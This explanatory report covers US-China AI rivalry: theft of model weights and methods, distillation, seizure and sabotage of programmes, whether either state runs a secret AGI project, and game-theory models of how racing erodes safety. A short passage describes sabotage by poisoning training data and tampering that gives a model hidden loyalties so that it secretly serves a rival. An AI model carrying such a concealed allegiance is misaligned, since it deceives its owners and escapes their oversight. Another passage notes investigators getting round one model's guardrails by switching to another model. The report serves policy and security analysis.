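# Rival states, secret AI programmes and the risk of theft or seizure

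## What states compete for and how a programme can be lost

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. Each wants the most capable systems for its economy, armed forces and intelligence services. They compete for frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The publicly known ones come from private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Much of the anxiety is about the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far above that level.

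A government competing with a rival state over AI worries that the rival may hide a programme or how far it has got. It also worries that the rival may take the results of the government's work instead of doing the work itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary who stole a leading model's weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make the race worse.

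### The parts of an AI programme

The physical part is specialised processors, or chips, installed by the thousand in data centres with large power supplies and cooling systems. The processing capacity they provide is called compute, and a programme needs it both to train a model and to run it.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units in which a number sets the strength of each connection. During training, software feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images or other examples and adjusts these numbers when the output is wrong. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights and the code to run them has the model. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

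Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work out of it, and a single copy needs far fewer chips than training does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. That estimate is old for this field and the number will have changed, but the gap explains why theft is appealing, because a thief skips the most expensive step. Running a model for thousands of users at once, however, takes thousands of chips.

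States also compete for know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new network design, a better way of cleaning data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of staff.

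Finally, states compete for data and people. The data includes text from across the internet, which anyone might collect, and filtered and specially written material that a developer has paid for. The people are researchers, engineers and everyone who keeps the machines running.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes chips, which are rivalrous because two parties cannot use the same processing time, from data, algorithms and trained models, which any number of parties can hold at once. A rival can therefore copy a model, but to get more chips it has to buy them, make them or physically take them. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, reportedly told his investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, a shortfall that spying on an American laboratory could not have filled. The figures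 come from leaked remarks, which Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026.

People fall between assets that can be copied and those that can only be taken. When a researcher changes sides, her old programme loses her work, but she can pass on what she knows without forgetting it. Substations, cooling plant and the building itself stay where they are, so a rival can only wreck them unless it invades and occupies them.

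The parts of a programme that are easy to copy are also hard to destroy, because the owner can keep spare copies. Deleting a weight file achieves little if there is another copy on a server elsewhere, but burning down a hall full of chips does considerable damage.

### Five kinds of loss

"Losing" a programme can mean that the owner no longer has it, or only that someone else now has it too. The five terms below cover both meanings.

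| Kind of loss | What the rival does | Does the owner keep what was taken? | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Copies the file that is the model | Yes | Possibly not |
| Theft of insights | Learns the owner's secret methods | Yes | Often not |
| Distillation | Trains its own model on the answers of the owner's model | Yes | Can see the traffic, though perhaps not who is behind it |
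| Seizure | Takes control of machines, staff or a running system by force, coercion or intrusion | No, apart from any spare copies of files | Almost always, unless the control is hidden |
| Sabotage | Damages the programme and gains nothing usable | Nothing is taken, but the owner loses whatever breaks | Yes if the damage is violent, perhaps not if it looks like a fault |

When a rival copies a model's weights, the owner's machines run as before, but the owner's lead over the rival, usually stated in months, shrinks. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) point out in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a frontier model's weight file can run to terabytes, and that copying it is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A transfer of that size gives security staff something to watch for. RAND's five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, grades a developer's defences by how capable an attacker they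 could stop. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. The public record cannot show whether nobody had managed one or whether one had gone undetected or undisclosed.

Insights can leak through much narrower channels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an adversary could obtain them, and the specialists they consulted worried most about the routes that involve people. Some of the most valuable ideas in the field are so compact that an overheard phone call could reveal them. Such a leak moves no files, so it sets off no alarm. The owner may begin to suspect it only when a rival's model shows the same technique, and even then the rival may have developed it independently.

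Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while stolen insights can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Anyone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each later generation of models. The distinction is not strict, because someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods used to produce them.

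A rival can distil a model without breaking in, by putting questions to it, often through ordinary paid accounts, and using the answers as training material. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but whether it is theft when a competitor does it is disputed. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an advisory in which American agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of the practice. Senior American officials have called it stealing. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models. This report calls distillation a "loss" without taking a side in the dispute. The model's owner may be able to detect it because the questions arrive at the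 owner's own servers. The advisory's warning signs include accounts that run around the clock and groups of accounts that act in sync, though intermediaries can hide who is asking.

Seizure ranges from soldiers occupying a data centre to hackers taking control of a running system, and how long it lasts depends on the method. Intruders who reach a company's chips over the network are easy to expel once detected, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Whoever physically holds the chips can disconnect everyone else. The owner of a captured data centre has therefore lost the machines for good, but may still have the model if a copy of the weights survives elsewhere.

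Some sabotage is obvious, such as an explosion, but other methods are harder to notice. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, lists attacks that degrade a model's capabilities, computational efficiency or reliability, for example by poisoning its training data. It rates states as the most likely attackers. Engineers whose new model disappoints will probably blame their own work first, because models often disappoint without sabotage. A rival could also tamper with a model so that it secretly serves the rival. *AI Integrity* classes such hidden loyalties separately, as subversion. In the terms used here, they are seizure of a running system, because the rival gains something, and they are the only form of seizure that an owner could miss for a long time.

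### Three hard cases

If a rival hires away a research team without detaining or coercing the researchers, this is not seizure. Whether it is theft depends on what they bring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition excludes general machine-learning knowledge that is already public, so a team that brings only skill and experience has stolen nothing. But a team that rebuilds its former employer's unpublished training method from memory has committed theft of insights, even if it took no documents. Most real hires presumably fall somewhere in between, and the researchers themselves might struggle to distinguish their own skill from their former employer's secrets. The former employer knows that the researchers have left but can't observe what they tell the rival.

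If a rival downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to take, it has what a thief would have, a working copy that the developer can never recall. But none of the five terms applies, because the developer gave the model away. The rival also doesn't get everything, since developers who publish weights usually keep back the training code and the data. Chinese companies have become major publishers of such models, and using a model from the other side of the rivalry is now routine. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, safety guardrails blocked its requests to proprietary models and it turned to a Chinese one. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*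 (2026) links the episode to GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Last, suppose troops take over a data centre and find that the operators have wiped the weights. The troops have seized compute but failed to steal a model. If the power is still on, their own engineers could use the chips without the original staff, either for a model of their own or for a published one. If another copy of the weights exists, the owner has lost only the chips. If not, the operators have destroyed the model to keep it out of enemy hands, and neither side has it. Hardware protection of the kind that *AI Security Priorities* discusses might one day save operators from having to wipe the weights in a hurry. The case also shows that the five terms apply to parts of a programme rather than to whole events, because if the operators had been slower, the same raid would have been both a seizure of chips and a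 theft of weights.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Writers on this subject almost automatically compare AI to the atomic bomb, and there have been calls in American politics for a "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison is partly sound. The original project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and Tschirhart and Stockton describe the secret town at Los Alamos, the separated working groups and the background checks on everyone. A state that wanted to guard an AI programme against the best foreign intelligence services would need many of the same precautions, but it would find staffing harder. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China, which complicates American security clearances, and engineers who dislike living at a secure site can take a job at a start-up.

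Chips are also roughly analogous to uranium, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests. Inspectors can count them, and very few firms can make the best ones. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The analogy is limited because using a chip doesn't consume it, and chips can do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

The comparison between bomb and AI programmes fails because their products differ. A bomb programme works to produce fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which large plants make slowly. A spy who copies a bomb's blueprints still has to obtain this material, and stealing it leaves the owner with less. An AI programme produces a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner still has the original.

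However, the file is useless without chips to run the model, whereas a finished bomb can go off without a factory behind it. If two states hold the same weights, the one with ten times the chips is stronger because it can run roughly ten times as many copies. The scarce thing in the nuclear case is the bomb itself, but in AI it is the chips, which are still needed after the model has been built.

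A commercial AI model can also be exposed through ordinary use, whereas a warhead can deter people without revealing its design to them. The model answers strangers' questions, and a rival could use those answers for distillation. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton in 2025 that there was not yet a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract the weights through the connection.

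## What the United States and China are building, and whether either runs a secret project

Talk of an "AI race" often combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI, that both are racing to build AGI, and that at least one of them has a covert project. A covert project here means a state-run effort to build frontier AI whose existence, size or progress the state hides. A government could want to lead in AI without caring about AGI, and it could race to build AGI openly.

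Both governments say they want to lead in AI. In October 2026 Donald Trump announced a task force "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Matthew Johnson, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But leading in AI can mean many things, including having the best factory robots or the most customers abroad.

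### The American government and its companies

The boldest official proposal for an American AGI programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, part of its November 2024 annual report to Congress, the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

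The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund contracts lasting several years between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. American agencies normally depend on yearly budgets, and a company is more likely to build a huge data centre for a customer who has committed for longer. The commissioners also proposed that the Defense Secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings that the Pentagon can attach to an order. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any without that rating, so a chip maker or a transformer factory would serve the AGI programme before its other customers.

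Neither mechanism needs secrecy or a government laboratory, since both work by paying private companies and giving them priority. The chapter also offers little support for the premise of a race. Its key findings on AI mention "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" in China to build advanced models, but none of them identifies a Chinese AGI programme. Congress has not publicly created the proposed American programme, and it often receives recommendations of this kind. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports 30 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on subjects from AI to undersea competition.

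Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had popularised a similar idea five months before the commissioners. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project, which he called "the Project", by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that officials would come to see superintelligence as decisive for military power and would no longer leave it to start-ups that could neither keep secrets from Chinese spies nor manage the technology's dangers. He expected the laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like those of defence contractors, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

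It is too early to judge his forecast because its deadline hasn't passed, but as of late November 2026, private firms still build America's publicly known frontier models. Two US government initiatives leave the companies in charge, though their names or publicity might suggest otherwise.

The first is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", which is meant to speed up research by giving scientists AI, supercomputers and quantum computers. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs it, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on research and development each year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports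 that he has started 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals. They cover national security as well as energy, health, space, biology and the physical sciences, so Genesis is not purely civilian.

Genesis has modest hardware by the standards of frontier AI. Its first supercomputer, Lux, has about 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Bengio and colleagues estimated that the first stage of training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Half of Lux's time goes to Genesis work such as designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows, and the rest is for sale.

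The Genesis Mission's funding is modest too. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, mostly as compute and access to models. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even if all the Genesis money were spent in a single year, it would be a little over 1 per cent of that. Both chambers of Congress have rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) recounts that Gil has also had to fend off reports that he is diverting other research funds to Genesis.

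*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Lindsey Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Here the US government is getting frontier AI from companies, and nothing public suggests that it is training its own.

The other initiative, the Super Intelligence Force of October 2026, is a committee. Its name sounds even more like an AGI project, but only because Trump has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence", a term that an executive order of 29 September adopted. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to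 the Hindustan Times, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members adopted their charter on 15 October. Their report to Trump is due 120 days later, in mid-February 2027. It is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At their first meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in three areas, including the control of AI models.

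No published account describes the Force as having chips, researchers or a model to train. So far, it isn't a regulator either. Trump has not said what powers it will have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes, and Democrats have complained that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government, which presupposes that they stay outside it.

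The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche announced it in November, saying that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

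Several writers have criticised the Manhattan Project comparison on these grounds. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the American government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, adds that today's central figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those of the 1940s were scientists, soldiers and officials. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

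America's race to AGI is mostly among companies, encouraged by a government that wants them to win. Only one official body has explicitly proposed AGI as a national goal, and its role is purely advisory.

### What Beijing wants

Chan told the House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He says they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will make many industries more productive. He cites the national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He argues that Chinese companies are simultaneously racing to make models cheaper to run, to get people around the world to adopt them, and to build AI into robots and vehicles.

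It is hard to infer China's aims from this behaviour because China currently lacks the money and chips for the alternative. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American export controls keep the best chips out of China's reach. A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips might also push efficiency and useful applications while it waited. Chan himself names limited compute and capital among the reasons for China's approach.

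Johnson, who works at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reads the same policies very differently. He argues that the Party treats frontier research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy, so evidence that it is pursuing adoption is not evidence that it isn't pursuing frontier research. Under what Beijing calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products. He concludes that AGI is now a top-priority project.

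Some of his evidence shows explicit official interest in AGI. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2020 and is tasked with building agents that have the core cognitive abilities of humans. In 2023 the city published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme with its own list of AGI subfields.

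Johnson's evidence about the national leadership is weaker because it depends more on his interpretation. He concedes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the standard Chinese term for AGI, but says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". He also quotes passages from the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 about scientific models, software agents and "AI-native enterprises". He calls this "applied AGI", but most of it would fit Chan's account just as well. The local programmes are also less focused on AGI than their titles suggest. For example, the competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications of general AI, and one of them came with a new centre for integrating AI with industry.

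*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes a position between Johnson's and Chan's. It considers four competing interpretations of what is happening in China and finds that the country's approach is a messy, unfinished mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is still not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. This reading is more recent than the other two and accommodates the facts that are awkward for each of them, but a mix of all four interpretations is hard to prove wrong.

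A better test might be how the Chinese state allocates its best chips, which are its scarcest resource. If AGI came first, officials would probably pool them for one or two developers. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. If the leaked remarks of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng are accurate, Huawei could give him only 16,000 chips of that generation, around 2 per cent as many, although he runs China's best-known AI laboratory and says he wants to build a frontier model. The simpler explanation is that Huawei has many customers and can't make enough chips for them, though a hidden project could also have taken the rest.

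Chan thinks China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for semiconductors. Huawei coordinates a state-backed network of chip factories and equipment makers, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around the export controls. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-making machine, which Western governments refuse to let China buy. This state-led crash programme would help a later push for AGI, but it would make just as much sense if the government only wanted a secure supply of chips.

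Some Chinese companies are as open about pursuing AGI as the American ones. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Those firms are racing to AGI, but on present evidence it is doubtful that this is also state policy.

### How far apart the two are

Chan puts China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch measured the gap with an index that combines many tests into one score. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in November of the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models, but also found that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

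Estimates like these differ partly because people compare different sets of models. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the best American ones are available only through their owners' services. The United States leads when all models are compared, but China looks strong among open-weight models alone. Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity, and the committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. A headline about China "catching up" may be based on either comparison.

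The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used, and a single figure in months averages over these differences. In an evaluation of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. Developers can also train towards well-known public tests, so a model may score close to the frontier on those tests but fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

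The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose an American model reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese model matches it in August. The lag is seven months on the day of the Chinese release, but if no better Chinese model appears before November, it will have grown to ten. The lag grows steadily between Chinese releases and drops with each one, so two careful analysts working a few weeks apart can get quite different answers.

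All of these comparisons also depend on models that outsiders can test. Companies in both countries have unreleased systems, and a covert project would not show up at all. The measured gap is therefore between the two countries' publicly available models, and it doesn't show that neither state has a better system in secret.

### Beijing Military City as a test case

The most specific public suggestion of a hidden AGI project concerns a military complex in southwest Beijing. The Financial Times reported that the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Drawing on that reporting, Joe Webster proposes in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex, which he accepts is probably a hardened command centre, may also hide a data-centre campus for AGI. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic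 Council, a Washington think tank, but was giving his personal opinion.

He argues that the site would suit a secret AI project. A military purpose would explain heavy security and give the government a cover story. Underground halls would be invisible to satellites, and a nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Training a very large model works best with all the chips on one site, because they must constantly exchange data and distance causes delays. Anyone planning such a project would therefore want a lot of land in one place.

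Webster says there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence.

Each step shows at most that the site could hold such a campus, which is also true of many other large, guarded sites in both countries. He also compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's planned data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but the Meta figure appears to be floor space. Meta announced about four million square feet of buildings, which is 92 acres, on a site of roughly 2,250 acres, so Beijing Military City is the smaller site.

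The remark about concealment needs care, because it can make a theory impossible to test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the site hides an AI campus, and that a review like Webster's would miss a real one half the time. If the review finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 2.6 per cent. If she thinks a review would miss a real campus nine times in ten, her estimate should fall only to about 4.5 per cent. Good concealment makes a failed search weaker evidence against the theory, but never makes it evidence for the theory.

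Evidence of an AI campus would be something that it needs and a command bunker doesn't, such as a power supply of the right size or deliveries of tens of thousands of chips. Webster offers no such evidence and doesn't claim to. His article is best read as a suggestion about where to look.

The rest of the public record doesn't establish a covert Chinese project either. The House committee had every reason to publicise one if it could, but its five published findings are about the spread of Chinese open-weight models, their price and performance, copying from American models, state support, and security risks. The report also has a classified annex, whose contents outsiders can't know. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a state-backed AGI effort with a public name and a public director, so it is evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but not that they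 are hiding a project.

There is no public evidence of a covert American project either, and the reasons for caution are the same. Congress debates the Genesis budget publicly, but a secret budget would not appear in that debate. A Chinese analyst who read American documents the way Johnson reads Chinese ones might well conclude that the state was directing a drive for superintelligence. She could cite an official call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, a science programme that the White House compared to the original Manhattan Project, and a "Super Intelligence Force" under the head of national intelligence with the Defense Secretary as a member. But she would be reading far too much into a commission's advice, a publicity line and a name the president liked. American readers of Chinese slogans can make the same mistake.

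### Should frontier work move into a secret project?

The strongest argument for such a move is security. Commercial laboratories hire quickly, serve customers over the internet and have to keep investors happy, none of which helps to keep out foreign spies. A state can impose precautions like those at Los Alamos and back them with criminal penalties for leaks. Aschenbrenner thought that private companies would never reach the necessary standard on their own. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so secrecy is no guarantee, but a closed military site is harder to steal from than an office building in San Francisco.

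Another argument is about control. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of "oligarchs". A government that owned the laboratories could decide what they build or stop them. But Ackerman wants nationalisation in the open, and his reasoning poorly supports a secret project, because voters and legislators can't hold officials to account for a programme they don't know about. Secrecy would move control from a few executives to a few officials, who might not use it better.

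A state could speed up AI development without hiding it. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and a state can jump queues for chips, power and building permits. The DX rating and long contracts that the commissioners proposed would do this for openly acknowledged private companies.

One drawback of a secret project is that it would be hard to staff. AI researchers are used to publishing, changing jobs and talking to each other, and many would refuse to stop. An American project would also struggle to get security clearances for its staff, because many AI researchers are Chinese. Chan notes that Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. China would face a similar problem, because its laboratories have earned foreign researchers' respect by publishing papers and model weights, and a secret project would have to stop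 publishing.

The people who did join would probably work more slowly. Guarding a secret means telling each team only what it needs to know, so one team can spend months on a problem that another has already solved. A secret project also lacks the millions of users who find a public model's faults for free. The slowdown is hard to estimate, and a big enough advantage in chips might outweigh it.

A secret project can't sell its product. American companies pay for data centres with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue. A government that replaced the companies would have to find hundreds of billions of dollars a year and hide the spending, and Congress has just balked at $1.2 billion for a public office. The government could leave the companies running and hide a smaller project alongside them, but that project might well be behind theirs.

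A secret project would also get less outside scrutiny. Journalists, academics and independent testers can examine a commercial model, at least after its release, and customers complain when it misbehaves. In a secret project, the people checking for dangerous behaviour would answer to the people who wanted results. Independent inspectors with security clearance could help, and some governments have managed to use them in other secret fields, but someone would have to set up the inspections in advance and defend them when they caused delays.

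The last drawback of secrecy is that a rival who discovers a hidden AGI project will probably assume the worst about its purpose and progress. The American think tank CNAS already recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. Chinese planners could make similar plans against an American project, and they'd have more reason to use them if they had just learned that Washington was hiding one while the two governments were setting up a channel to talk about AI.

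Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between keeping a programme's details secret and hiding its existence. A state can guard a model's weights and the methods behind it while admitting that the programme exists, much as it admits to having submarines without publishing the plans. This provides most of the protection against theft. Hiding the programme's existence as well adds some protection, because thieves can't target a programme they don't know about. But it also causes most of the alarm, and it works only until somebody notices physical signs of the programme, such as power lines.

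## How a race between states changes the care they take

Keeping control of a very capable AI system takes time, because its developers have to test it, work out why it misbehaves and sometimes leave it switched off until they have fixed the problem. A state with a rival close behind may decide it can't spare that time. Economists and philosophers have studied this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models are far simpler than the world, but building one requires writing down assumptions that politicians arguing about an "AI race" usually leave out.

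### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI either works as intended or causes a disaster for everyone. The probability that it works equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions.

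A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other team winning. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer the disaster.

For teams that know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues give the result with hardly any working, but with two teams the steps are short. Call the leader's lead D, its safety s and the follower's enmity e. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI then works with that probability, so winning is worth almost s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e when it does, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The follower therefore cuts corners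 to win only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

s = D/e,

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

When enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.4 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the follower minds losing only half as much, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 with the same lead.

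The paper does not discuss theft, so this example is the report's own. Suppose that enmity is 1 and a thief copies enough of the leader's work to cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1. If the leader finds out, it lowers its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If it doesn't notice, it keeps its safety level at 0.4, and the thief can overtake it with a level just under 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster about 70 per cent. In this model, the victim loses the race if it doesn't notice the theft, but the world is in less danger than if it does. If the lead stays larger than the enmity, theft does not reduce safety.

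The model's mechanism is more believable than its percentages. Precautions use up some of a leader's lead, so as the lead shrinks, the leader can take fewer of them before a rival catches up. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability or safety on such a scale. In the model, two equally capable teams also take no precautions at all, which is hard to believe of any government.

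### More knowledge, more danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other. They compared teams that know no team's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting.

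For two teams with enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only when that capability is low. Since the more capable team wins, the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, which can easily happen even when both teams are strong.

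Which level of information is riskiest can change when enmity is low and capability matters little. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when everything is public. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent.

A spy who steals nothing and only reports a rival's progress could therefore make a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. The same report might make a race between milder rivals safer. But ignorance causes unusually little alarm in the model, because teams that know nothing about each other still know the range of possible capabilities and have no reason to imagine the worst. A government that knows nothing about a rival's programme may well assume that it is losing. The model also doesn't cover cases where only one side is informed, as happens when a spy succeeds. Armstrong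 and colleagues note that secrecy can obstruct the trust that an agreement needs.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. When teams' capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 1, the risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether two selfish states could both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins.

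The choice depends mainly on C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all. A further quantity, σ, sets how often luck beats capability. If s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike, then:

- a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1;
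- it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

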